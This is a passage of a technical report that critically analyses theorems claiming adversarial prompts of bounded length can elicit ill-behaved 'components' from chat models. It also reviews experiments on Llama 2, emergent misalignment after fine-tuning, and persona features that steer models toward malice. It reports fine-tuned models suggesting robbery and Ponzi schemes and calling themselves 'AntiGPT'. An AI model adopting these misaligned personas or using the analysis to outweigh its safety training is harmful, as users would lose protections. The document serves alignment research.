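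The required prompt length grows as α shrinks, and Wolf and colleagues see a "silver lining" in this because a limit on prompt length might then serve as a safeguard. Theorem 1 doesn't prove this, because it only gives a sufficient length, and a shorter prompt might also work if its sentences carry more evidence than average. To prove that a length limit is safe, we'd need a cap on the evidence a single sentence can provide. The April 2023 version included such a cap, defined so that no text could shift the log-odds by more than some constant c. If that held for every sentence, no prompt shorter than about ln(1/α)/c sentences could bring the ill-behaved component to even odds. The published version replaces this cap with a limit on the variance of the evidence, which still allows rare sentences that carry far more evidence than usual.

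### Theorem 2: a fixed prefix that encourages good behavior

Developers often put a fixed instruction to be helpful and harmless before the user's text. If the model is treated as a mixture of components, this prefix is evidence for the well-behaved component, and an attacker's prompt has to outweigh it with contrary evidence.

Let the prefix s₀ have |s₀| sentences, and suppose that it is a random text from P₊. By Theorem 2, there is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a prompt that brings the expected score below γ + ε and has a length of

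(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) + (β′/β) · |s₀| + (σ/β) · √(|s₀|/δ) + 1

The first part is the length from Theorem 1, and the other terms compensate for the prefix. β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence, in nats per sentence, that text from P₊ provides in favor of P₊. The prefix therefore sets the attacker back by up to β′ · |s₀| nats on average, and the attacker recovers β nats with each sentence.

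The square-root term allows for prefixes that contain more evidence than average. It relies on a condition called σ-similarity, under which the variance of the evidence in n sentences is less than nσ², a bound that grows with n as the variance would if the sentences were independent. Cantelli's inequality then limits how often a prefix can exceed the average by a large amount.

The final 1 stands for an ill-behaved sentence at the start of the attacker's text. After a well-behaved prefix, the two components might continue similarly, so Theorem 2 assumes that they are distinguishable after any text that ends with an ill-behaved sentence. It also assumes that every ill-behaved sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, whatever came before it, so the added sentence doesn't increase the weight of the well-behaved component.

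For the component with a weight of one in a billion, let β be 5 as before, β′ be 7.5, σ be 1.75 and δ be 0.1. A prefix of four sentences then raises the sufficient length of the attacker's prompt from about 5 sentences to about 14, and a prefix of eight raises it to about 21. The square-root term matters less as the prefix grows, so each sentence added to a long prefix raises the sufficient length by about one and a half sentences.

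A developer who chooses the prefix carefully may do better than this, because a well-chosen sentence can carry more evidence than a typical one. But any prefix that P₋ could have produced carries only finite evidence, so under the theorem's conditions a long enough prompt can outweigh it.

### Theorem 3: refusals as evidence

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. At the start, the well-behaved component has nearly all the weight, so the first replies almost certainly come from it. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model declines because such statements are harmful, that refusal is much more likely under P₊ than under P₋, so it counts as evidence for the well-behaved component for the rest of the conversation.

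Theorem 3 treats each reply in the way that Theorem 2 treats a prefix. For n replies a₁ … aₙ, the total amount of text that the user needs is at most

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) + Σ [ (β′/β) · |aᵢ| + (σ/β) · √(n|aᵢ|/δ) ] + n

sentences, where the sum runs over the replies. With the same numbers as before and three replies of two sentences each, this comes to about 25 sentences, compared with five for a single prompt. The upper limit on the evidence from replies, β′, now has to hold after any text that ends with an ill-behaved sentence, since the replies follow the attacker's messages.

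The model's replies can also outweigh the user's messages. With these numbers, a two-sentence refusal can add up to 15 nats on average in favor of the well-behaved component. A user who writes two sentences per turn, at 5 nats each, adds only 10 nats in favor of the badly behaved one and could fall further behind with every exchange. Wolf and colleagues describe this as the model's resistance to misalignment. It means that starting with messages that are too short makes the model harder to misalign.

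The formula assumes that every reply works against the attacker. This overstates the attacker's difficulty once the ill-behaved component has gained most of the weight, because the replies then provide evidence for that component. The April 2023 version of Wolf and colleagues' paper also included a result about this later stage, that restoring good behavior takes about as much text as disrupting it did. The published version omits that result and one about eliciting bad behavior through characters, and adds a theorem about systems that sample several answers and keep the best.

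### The experiment with Llama 2 13B chat

Later versions of the paper also report measurements on Llama 2 13B chat, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2023. Meta had post-trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Wolf and colleagues chose two behaviors, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. The collection covers more than 100 behaviors, with 500 statements expressing the desired side of each and 500 expressing the undesired side.

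There is no known way to extract a component from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of the chat model on the undesired statements until it wrote similar text. An earlier check used pairs of fine-tuned copies of two older base models, LLaMA 7B and 30B, with one well-behaved and one ill-behaved copy in each pair. Classifying statements by comparing their probabilities under the two copies was typically more than 95% accurate, which suggests that this sort of training separates the two sides of a behavior.

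Wolf and colleagues first measured β, β′ and σ, using the unmodified chat model as the well-behaved component. The stand-in wrote prompts of various lengths and generated 64 eight-token continuations of each. They then calculated how much more probable these continuations were under the stand-in than under the chat model. For agreeableness, the average evidence stayed between about 20 and 30 nats, which they took as estimates of β and β′. The variance suggested a σ² of about 50, so σ is about 7. For anti-immigration, β was about half as large. The estimate for agreeableness hardly changed when the stand-in's text followed a neutral passage and one ill-behaved sentence, which is the situation that matters for Theorems 2 and 3.

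A β of 20 is very high. It means each sentence multiplies the odds by almost 500 million, so two sentences would be enough for the component with a weight of one in a billion. The true value per sentence may be higher still, because most sentences are longer than eight tokens and the additional tokens can't lower the average evidence. The estimates of β′ and σ are less reliable. Theorem 2 uses both to describe text written by the well-behaved component, but the experiment measured them on text written by the stand-in for the ill-behaved one, and the divergence is not symmetric.

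The second measurement concerned the shift in behavior itself. Here the chat model represented the whole mixture, and a new stand-in, trained on the same kind of statements in a different format, represented the ill-behaved component. If a model is a mixture that contains P₋, then for the prompts in the proof the divergence between P₋ and the model after n sentences must be less than

ln(1 + e^(ln(1/α) − βn))

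This limit starts near ln(1/α), falls by about β with each sentence, and flattens close to zero after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. The measured divergence for agreeableness fell in roughly this way. Wolf and colleagues fitted a straight line to the measurements for the first three sentences, and it reached zero at about three sentences.

They also gave the chat model ten prompts from the stand-in, sampled 32 answers after each sentence of each prompt, and classified each answer by hand as good or bad according to its first sentence. After one sentence, all the answers were still good. The shift to bad answers came after about three sentences, close to the length from the fitted line. Some answers showed the bad behavior and others were attempts to avoid it, as one would expect if two components were competing. A standard prefix that encouraged good behavior delayed the shift by about one sentence.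 This agrees with the direction of Theorem 2 but doesn't test it closely, because under the estimates from the first measurement, even a one-sentence prefix could add about 3.6 sentences.

### What the stand-in can tell us

In the experiment, a few sentences of text from a badly behaved model could move this chat model from good answers to bad ones, even though Wolf and colleagues had no access to any of its actual components. This removes one practical objection to the theorem, that nobody could ever find the prompts it proves exist. However, the experiment tested one fairly small model from 2023, and the shift after three sentences may not carry over to later models.

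The evidence that the chat model is a mixture is much weaker. Wolf and colleagues argue that the stand-in should resemble a real component if the model's original training text contained similar material. But the statements in the collection by Perez and colleagues came largely from a language model, and the stand-in began as a copy of the chat model after post-training, so it could differ considerably from any distribution in the original training text.

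The agreement between the fitted line and the hand-classified answers is also weak evidence that the model is a mixture. When the divergence between two models is close to zero, they give nearly the same answers, whatever the reason. A model that had no fixed components and only adapted its style to the preceding text would also become more like the stand-in as the prompt grew longer, and its answers would turn bad at about the same point.

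The two measurements also describe different ill-behaved components. Across both behaviors, Wolf and colleagues put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which corresponds to a prior weight between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Since the fitted line for agreeableness reached zero after three sentences, its slope implies a β between 6 and 10, not 20. With the same prior weights, a β of 20 would produce the shift after only one or two sentences.

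The first stand-in can hardly be a component of the chat model. A mixture gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so the total evidence for P₋ against the mixture cannot exceed ln(1/α), however long the text is. If the divergence stayed at 20 nats per sentence for five sentences, ln(1/α) would have to be at least 100, and α would be below 10⁻⁴³. Wolf and colleagues deliberately used a stand-in whose text the chat model resisted, so that the chat model could serve as the well-behaved component. The figure of 20 therefore illustrates how different two models can be, but does not estimate how quickly a prompt would bring out something already inside Llama 2.

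## The assumptions the theorem needs

Whether Theorem 1 applies to a real chatbot depends on whether the chatbot satisfies its premises. Wolf and colleagues discuss several of the premises in an appendix on the limitations of their framework, and relax one in another appendix. Some premises are stricter than the conclusion needs, but the conclusion can fail completely if the ill-behaved component has no fixed weight.

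### A fixed weight in texts of every length

The theorem requires the ill-behaved component to have a weight α above zero that stays the same however long the text is. A distribution P contains a component P₋ with weight α exactly when

P(x) ≥ α · P₋(x) for every text x

because whatever remains after subtracting α · P₋(x) can then serve as the other component.

A model could write a bad sentence (score −1) with probability p = 0.000001 and otherwise a good one (score +1), whatever came before. Every bad text then has a positive probability, since the model writes n bad sentences in a row with probability pⁿ. Yet no prompt changes the expected score, which is always 0.999998. This counterexample is original to this report and doesn't come from Wolf and colleagues.

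The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no ill-behaved component. Suppose it contained one that writes only bad sentences. That component would begin every text with n bad sentences, while the whole model does so with probability pⁿ. By the inequality above, α could be at most pⁿ, which is one in a trillion for two sentences and 10⁻⁶⁰ for ten. This bound holds for every n, so α must be zero.

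Theorem 1 requires only a component whose expected score is below zero after every text, not one that writes only bad sentences. With scores of +1 and −1, each of this component's sentences is still more likely to be bad than good, so at least half of its first n sentences are bad with probability at least one half. The model writes such a text with probability at most (2√p)ⁿ, or 0.002ⁿ. So α is at most 2 · 0.002ⁿ for every n, and again it has to be zero.

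Real models have a context window, and Wolf and colleagues note that their definitions could be restricted to texts that fit in it. With a limit of N sentences, the counterexample does contain an always-bad component, with weight α = p^N, but the theorem's conclusion still fails. For N = 100, ln(1/α) is about 1,382 nats and each bad sentence provides 13.8, so the theorem's prompt would have more than 100 sentences and wouldn't fit in the window.

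Wolf and colleagues claim more in their abstract than they prove. The abstract covers any behavior with a "finite probability of being exhibited by the model", and they infer that weakening a behavior without removing it leaves a model unsafe against adversarial prompts. Their proof covers only behavior that belongs to a component with a fixed weight. In the counterexample, bad behavior has a finite probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The model still isn't perfectly safe, because someone who sampled a million sentences would have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad one.

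In the appendix on limitations, Wolf and colleagues explain more clearly that they assume a mixture over whole texts, not over single replies. The prompt changes the weights in a mixture over whole texts, whereas in a mixture over single replies they would be the same after every prompt, as in the counterexample. They prefer the mixture over whole texts because the output of real language models depends strongly on context.

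That is a good reason to think chatbots don't resemble the counterexample, but it doesn't establish a fixed weight. In some possible models, bad text makes further bad text more likely only up to a point, say from one in a million to one in a thousand. These models also depend on context, yet the calculation above with p = 0.001 shows that they have no ill-behaved component either. Only experiments can show whether trained models are closer to these models or to a true mixture.

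### Evidence that keeps accumulating

Distinguishability prevents the evidence per sentence from shrinking to zero as the text grows. If the first sentence instead provided 5 nats and each later sentence provided half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 10 nats. A component with a weight of one in a billion needs 20.7 nats to reach even odds, so if no text provided more than 10, the component's weight would never rise above about 0.002%.

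Slower fading does less damage. In their appendix on this premise, Wolf and colleagues allow the evidence from the next sentence to shrink as the preceding text s grows, as long as it stays above

β / |s|^η

where |s| is the number of sentences so far and η is at least 0 and below 1. The total from n sentences then grows roughly as β · n^(1−η), which has no upper limit, so a long enough prompt still exists. (They state this condition for every text, though the proof only needs it on average over text from P₋.)

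However, the prompt can become much longer. The table shows how many sentences it takes to reach the 24.4 nats that Theorem 1 requires for a weight of one in a billion and a margin ε of 0.1.

| Evidence from sentence number k | Sentences needed, β = 5 | Sentences needed, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β (no fading) | 5 | 49 |
| β/√k | 10 | about 630 |
| β/k | 74 | about 10²¹ |
| β/k² | never enough | never enough |

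The first two rows satisfy the relaxed condition, and the third narrowly fails it. In the third case a prompt still exists in principle, but nobody could ever write it if the components are weakly distinguishable.

Fading evidence protects a model less than the last row suggests. If the evidence fades to nothing, the two components must be continuing the text in nearly the same way. So if P₋ is still behaving badly, P₊ must be too, and so must the whole model, even though the weight of P₋ has hardly changed.

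A short argument, which Wolf and colleagues don't use, makes this precise. Because the total evidence for P₋ against the whole model can't exceed ln(1/α), at least one of the first N sentences from P₋ must provide no more than ln(1/α)/N on average. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small, then guarantees a prompt of fewer than N sentences after which the model's expected score is at most

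γ + √(2 · ln(1/α) / N)

For a weight of one in a billion, N has to be 166 for a margin of 0.5 and 4,145 for a margin of 0.1. These prompts are far longer than five sentences, but the argument assumes only a fixed weight and a component that stays bad, not distinguishability. Such a prompt therefore exists whatever the value of β, which only determines how short it can be.

### A component that is bad after every prompt

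The expected score of P₋ must stay at or below γ after every possible prompt, even one that P₋ would never generate. Hardly any character could satisfy this, since even a man who rants about immigrants will still tell you the boiling point of water. One of Wolf and colleagues' measurements also suggests this. When the stand-in for the ill-behaved component and the chat model both continued a neutral passage, the divergence between them was lower than with no prompt, and it rose again once an ill-behaved sentence followed. So even a copy fine-tuned only on undesired statements seems to have written more like the ordinary chat model after neutral text.

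The proof uses this condition only in its last step, and only for one prompt. That prompt must provide enough evidence for P₋, and P₋ must still behave badly after it. Requiring bad behavior after every prompt is a simple way to guarantee both. Without this requirement, a character might behave well after the text that best identifies him. For example, a detailed confession identifies a fraudster beyond doubt, but his next sentence could be an honest apology.

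We can replace this condition with a weaker, more realistic one. Suppose P₋ still behaves badly after 90% of its own long texts, and 80% of all its long texts provide enough evidence. Then both are true of at least 70% of the texts, so a suitable prompt exists. An obsessive or consistently malicious character could meet this condition.

It still excludes characters whose bad behavior is rare. An accountant who is honest all year and falsifies one report has a high expected score after almost any text, so the negative γ that the theorem requires doesn't exist. To cover him, we'd have to score his answer to one particular request. The prompt would need to establish that he is speaking and then make the request, and the request couldn't be strong evidence that the speaker is someone else.

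### The user's words as evidence about the Assistant

In the theorem, a prompt is text that the ill-behaved component might have written itself. But in a chat, the user writes the prompt, and markers separate the user's turns from the Assistant's, so a reader wouldn't normally take the user's insults as a sign that the Assistant is rude.

To express this as a mixture, let P₋ be a distribution over whole conversations with an ill-behaved Assistant, and P₊ a distribution over those with a well-behaved one. If users write the same things in both, P₋(x)/P₊(x) equals 1 for every opening message x, so the weight of P₋ stays at α however long the message is. Theorem 3, which covers conversations, avoids this problem by joining all the turns into one string and assuming the user can always find messages that provide β nats per sentence.

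*Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 report by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, also centers on the distinction between a model's own words and other people's. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from demonstrations by an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks a box at random. But in the demonstrations the chosen box always held the prize, so a model that treats its own choice like the expert's becomes certain of winning, when the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this false certainty a self-delusion.

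To avoid it, the model has to leave its own choice out of the evidence. If θ is the hidden fact, a the model's action and o what it then observes, the two ways of updating are

- counting the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula lacks the factor P(a | θ), so the model learns from the results of its action but not from having chosen it. Ortega and colleagues illustrated the difference with a gambling problem in which one of five options pays best. When a model counted its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown, it settled on a wrong option. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best option by the end of each run.

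For chatbots, Ortega and colleagues classify the user's words as observations and the model's own words as interventions. This supports counting a user's message as evidence, but doesn't settle what it is evidence about. In their discussion of language models, the hidden fact is something like the intention or emotional state of the people writing the prompt. A message is evidence about the Assistant only if, in the training text, how people write is correlated with how others answer them. That seems likely for forum threads, where hostile posts attract hostile replies.

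Their classification of the model's own words as interventions conflicts with Theorem 3, which counts every well-behaved reply as evidence for the well-behaved component. If a model treated its replies as interventions, a refusal would provide no such evidence for the user to outweigh. But the model would also select its character again at every turn, using only the evidence in the user's messages, so its conversations wouldn't come from a mixture of consistent characters.

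Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning on an action is correct when the action comes first and determines the hidden fact. Opening a box doesn't meet this condition, because the prize is already in place. But nothing outside the text determines which character a language model is speaking as, so its first rude reply may determine the character. If so, Wolf and colleagues are right to count the replies.

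Chat models differ in how they treat message roles. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models with public weights by placing the same short, neutral descriptions in Assistant, User and System messages (System messages normally hold the developer's instructions). In 13 models, the internal representation of the Assistant version was clearly distinct from the other two. Only seven of those 13 could also recognize the message as their own when asked who wrote it.

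In the 12 models that did neither, the role mattered little. Changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the text typically altered the model's next-token predictions 81% as much as moving the text from the User to the Assistant did. In the seven models that recognized their own messages, the figure was 8%. In six of those seven, Li and colleagues also replaced a small part of the internal representation of an Assistant message with the corresponding part for the same text as a User message. The models then almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own.

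For the 12 models, treating the conversation as one string looks like a reasonable approximation. For the seven, ill-behaved text from a user might provide much less evidence about the Assistant than the same text in an Assistant turn. The experiment doesn't show this, because it used neutral texts and didn't test whether they changed the character of later replies.

Other studies find that models often separate roles weakly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned models to follow instructions in the system message and to treat the user's message only as data. The models often relied on proxies for the role, such as the type of task or how close a passage was to the start of the text. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the two messages, the output stayed largely the same. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of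 several people or things, found no internal slot reserved for the user or for the Assistant.

Some evidence points in the other direction. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models took over one speaker's part after five turns of a dialogue. Their style reflected the earlier turns, but how it did so depended on which speaker they were replacing. It is unclear whether this carries over to open-ended conversations in which the model has no existing speaker to imitate.

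Another difficulty is that P₋(x)/P₊(x) depends on how well each component predicts what users write. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) studies the text chat models produce when they write the user's turn, and treats this as something models can attempt without explicit training. The evidence a user's message provides would then depend on an ability that post-training may have changed little.

A user's text can change which character a model answers as, even when the model's training has a different aim. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained to be less sycophantic sometimes replied as a character in the user's own story instead of as the assistant. Another round of training that favored replies in the assistant's voice made this much less common.

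Layout also mattered in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The chat model shifted toward bad behavior when given text from the stand-in that separated its statements with the model's own markers for chat turns, but resisted text from the stand-in that used ordinary line breaks. The evidence in a prompt therefore can't depend only on what its sentences mean.

### A prompt that fits and that someone can find

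An attacker can't use a prompt that is too long for the context window, even if it exists mathematically. A window of 4,000 tokens holds about 200 sentences of 20 tokens each. If the prompt has to provide 24.4 nats, 200 sentences are enough when β is at least 0.12. With a window of a million tokens, a β of 0.0005 would be enough. Longer windows therefore make this premise much easier to satisfy, unless the evidence fades quickly or the weight shrinks as the window grows, as it does in the counterexample.

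The prompt also has to be findable. Theorem 5, which Wolf and colleagues prove in another appendix, covers prompts drawn at random from the ill-behaved component. Like Theorem 2, it assumes σ-similarity, which limits how much the evidence varies. If a random prompt from P₋ has more than

max{ (2/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4), 4σ²/(β²δ) }

sentences, it brings the model's expected score below γ + ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

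The first quantity is twice the length in Theorem 1. A random text can provide less evidence than average, so the proof assumes only that it provides at least half the average, which doubles the number of sentences needed. The second quantity makes the prompt long enough for this assumption to be safe. The average evidence grows in proportion to n, but the typical deviation from it grows only in proportion to √n, so falling short by half becomes less likely as n grows.

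With the weight of one in a billion and the earlier values of 5 for β, 1.75 for σ and 0.1 for ε, ten sentences are enough for a 90% chance of success. For a 99% chance, the second quantity determines the length, which rises to about 50 sentences. So most long texts from the ill-behaved component would work as the prompts in the theorem.

But nobody has the ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues concede this in their appendix on limitations, and reply that any text will do if it is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊, including text from a stand-in. Whether a particular stand-in can produce such text depends on how well it imitates P₋. If a stand-in Q writes the prompt, the average evidence for P₋ is the difference between two divergences:

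D(Q‖P₊) − D(Q‖P₋)

If Q is 30 nats per sentence away from the well-behaved component and 25 away from the ill-behaved one, each sentence of its text provides 5 nats of evidence for the ill-behaved component. If those distances are reversed, the same text strengthens the well-behaved component. A stand-in can be very unpleasant and still fail in this way, because P₋ has its own style of unpleasantness. Nobody can calculate the two divergences for a real chatbot without knowing its components, so an attacker has to try a stand-in and see whether it works. This worked on Llama 2 13B chat, but we can't infer from the theorem how hard the search would be for another model.

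### From single sentences to whole tasks

The theorem scores only one sentence, but many of the harms people worry about would take pages of correct and connected text. In a true mixture this matters less than one might expect, because once a prompt has given P₋ a weight of 99%, there is a 99% chance that P₋ writes the entire continuation, however long it is.

However, a component that is likely to behave badly at every step can still fail at a long harmful task. Suppose that each sentence P₋ writes has a 95% chance of being bad, independently of the others, so its expected score per sentence is −0.9. A harmful task requires 20 bad sentences in a row, and a whole answer scores −1 if it completes the task and +1 if it doesn't. P₋ completes the task only 36% of the time, so its expected score per answer is +0.28. Scoring larger units of text can therefore make γ positive, in which case the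 theorem doesn't apply.

Conversely, each email in a fraud may look ordinary and score well by itself. Under a theorem about single sentences, the character who writes these emails would not count as badly behaved, because the fraud would count as bad behavior only if the whole correspondence were scored.

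## Whether trained models contain separable characters

People who say a language model contains many characters may mean any of three things. They may mean that its output distribution is a weighted sum of several writers' distributions. They may mean that its behavior switches between a few ways of writing as evidence builds up in the prompt. Or they may mean that its activations, the numbers the network calculates on the way to a prediction, represent different characters differently. A model can have any of these properties without the others. Only the weighted sum is a premise of Theorem 1.

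### Splitting a model by the sources of its training text

Wolf and colleagues argue from the sources of the training text, and their argument is exact for the text itself. If 5% of the documents come from one forum, that forum is a component of the mixture with a weight of 0.05. The argument is weaker for a network trained on that text.

One difficulty is that a single source can contain several characters. A forum has kind and cruel members, and a novel has a villain and a narrator who disapproves of him. A component made from such a source would behave well after much of its own text, so it wouldn't be reliably bad in the way the theorem requires. We could split the text by author instead, as Andreas did in his toy encyclopedia, but then a villain who exists only in other people's stories would have no component of his own.

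A trained network also only approximates its training text, and training does little to correct its errors about rare sources. Suppose that one document in a million comes from an ill-behaved source, and that no other source could have produced it. A network that gave these documents e¹⁰⁰ times too little probability would have an average loss only about 0.0001 nats per document higher than a perfect predictor's, but the error would raise ln(1/α) from 14 nats to 114. Real networks are probably not this wrong, because ill-behaved documents share most of their language with other documents. Still, a source's share of the training text doesn't determine its weight in the model, and post-training changes the model further.

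Switching behavior follows from a mixture but doesn't prove one, as the coin-flip experiments and the shift in Llama 2's answers both showed. Internal representations are even less closely related to the theorem. The model that writes a bad sentence one time in a million, whatever came before, could contain a neuron that is active exactly when the next sentence will be bad. Forcing that neuron on would make every sentence bad, although no prompt could have that effect. Conversely, a giant table listing the probability of every text could be a perfect mixture with no internal representation of anything.

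Evidence from inside networks matters because nobody can check a condition on every possible text. If a network tracks who is speaking and its estimate stays stable, a mixture of characters approximates its behavior well.

### Adding characters and combining traits

A mixture adds up the probabilities of whole characters, whereas a network can combine separate traits. Suppose a model has two voices, a liar who is sarcastic in 90% of his sentences and honest in 10%, and a doctor who is sarcastic in 10% and honest in 90%. Within each voice, the two traits are independent. The last column of the table shows a model that has separate settings for sarcasm and honesty instead of voices, with both settings turned up.

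| Kind of sentence | Liar | Doctor | Equal mixture of the two | Both traits turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic and honest | 9% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Sarcastic and dishonest | 81% | 1% | 41% | 9% |
| Plain and honest | 1% | 81% | 41% | 9% |
| Plain and dishonest | 9% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

No prompt can make the mixture write as a sarcastic, honest doctor. Each of its two voices produces sentences that are both sarcastic and honest 9% of the time, so changing the voices' weights doesn't change that rate. The chance of ten such sentences in a row is about 3 in 100 billion, compared with 12% for the model with separate settings for sarcasm and honesty.

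The last column comes from multiplying. At its final step, a language model gives each token a score and makes the token's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If two directions in the activations add amounts aᵢ and bᵢ to the score sᵢ of token i, then

p(i) ∝ exp(sᵢ + aᵢ + bᵢ) = exp(sᵢ) · exp(aᵢ) · exp(bᵢ)

This is exact only for directions at the last layer, because later layers transform the output of earlier ones. In the table, all four kinds of sentence are equally likely at first. The sarcasm setting multiplies the weight of sarcastic sentences by nine, and the honesty setting does the same for honest ones. Sentences that are both sarcastic and honest therefore have a weight of 81, those that are only one or the other have a weight of 9, and those that are neither have a weight of 1.

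A mixture can represent a sarcastic doctor if it has a component for that character. But 20 traits with two settings each combine to make more than a million characters, and the mixture needs a separate component for each. A network needs only 20 directions, one for each trait.

None of this refutes the theorem. If a model chooses a strength for every trait at the start of a text and keeps it throughout, its output distribution is a mixture with one component for each combination of strengths. If five traits each have an independent 1% chance of an ill-behaved setting, the character with all five has a weight of one in 10 billion, and a prompt must supply about 23 nats of evidence to bring it to even odds. But if the strengths change from sentence to sentence, the chance that a text is ill-behaved throughout may shrink as the text gets longer, and the ill-behaved character would then have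 no fixed weight.

### Clusters of statements in LLaMA

Wolf and colleagues looked for the two components inside LLaMA 7B and 13B. They recorded the activations at the last token of each statement from Perez and colleagues' collection. Then, for each of 100 behaviors, they trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two sets of points. On average, it classified 95.2% of the statements correctly in the smaller model and 95.6% in the larger one. The activations therefore contain information about whether a statement is, say, hostile to immigrants. But a model could distinguish such statements without containing two separate characters, just as a reader can tell a hostile letter from a friendly one without having two personalities.

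To get from clusters to a mixture, Wolf and colleagues write the activations as an ill-behaved part plus a remainder. Each token's score is then a sum b + g, where b comes from the ill-behaved part and g from the remainder. The exponential of a sum doesn't split into two separate terms:

e^(b+g) = 1 + (e^b − 1) + (e^g − 1) + (e^b − 1)(e^g − 1)

Wolf and colleagues assign the term e^b − 1 to the ill-behaved component and everything else to the well-behaved one. For a token with b = 3 and g = 1, the total e^(b+g) is 54.6, of which the ill-behaved term contributes 19.1 and the product (e^b − 1)(e^g − 1) contributes 32.8. Most of this token's probability therefore comes from the two parts acting together. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge the mixed terms but argue that the ill-behaved share is still substantial if g is small enough compared with b.

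The split has other problems. Adding 1 to g for every token reduces the ill-behaved share of this token from 35% to 13%, even though the model's probabilities don't change, because they're rescaled to sum to one. For any token with a negative b, e^b − 1 is negative, so it can't be a probability. The split also applies only to the next token, while the theorem requires a mixture over whole texts. The clusters are evidence of distinct representations, but they don't provide a component of such a mixture.

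### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona" feature

Better evidence that networks represent something like characters comes from an unexpected result of fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

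In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

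A model trained on written bad answers might learn malice from details of their wording. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The reward, a single number, carries far less information than a written answer, but the model still became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

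To find that representation they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a very large stock. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them correspond to a recognizable concept. The search went as follows:

1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, which gave 2.1 million features.
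2. They measured how much more active each feature became after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 test questions, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the model with each candidate, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malice.

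The autoencoder was trained without the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning on bad advice seems to have amplified something GPT-4o had already learned. But the method is biased toward this conclusion, because an autoencoder trained on pre-training text has features for what occurs in that text and could easily miss a representation that fine-tuning created.

### Several kinds of villain

The result also holds in smaller, open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' responses to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. The researchers then selected about 30 features per model, mostly from descriptions of what activates each feature, and used them to steer models that had not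 been fine-tuned on the harmful answers.

One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which normally activates on attempts to unlock an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Harmful fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time in any of the four models. That feature was an exception, since only a fifth of the selected features induced any misalignment. Even so, the selected features in the three smaller models produced misaligned answers at average rates of 2% to 5%, compared with 0.2% or less for features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most.

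The features that induced misalignment brought out more than one character. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest produced three different answers to the same question: a megalomaniac's demand for worship, strict rules about the roles of men and women, and a call for mass mobilization. The features that induced misalignment best were also not always the ones that removed it when subtracted. An ill-behaved component, if there is one, would have to be a group of quite different characters. Theorem 1 allows that, since P₋ can itself be a mixture.

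Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. They suggest that the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. The form could matter because a tyrannical answer to a user's question is evidence about the character of whoever is answering, which a story about a tyrant doesn't provide. If so, training a model on stories about villains isn't enough to make it play the Assistant as a villain; something in the training must also connect villains with the Assistant.

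### Trait directions and the Assistant Axis

Sparse autoencoders aren't the only way to find such directions. Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a description of a trait in ordinary language and automatically extract what they call a persona vector. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this is a difference between two averages:

v = (average activation when the model shows the trait) − (average activation when it does not)

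Adding v strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues did this for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors respond to fine-tuning data, system prompts and examples in the prompt. A prompt and a training run can therefore push a model along the same direction, but this doesn't establish that either one changes a character's prior weight.

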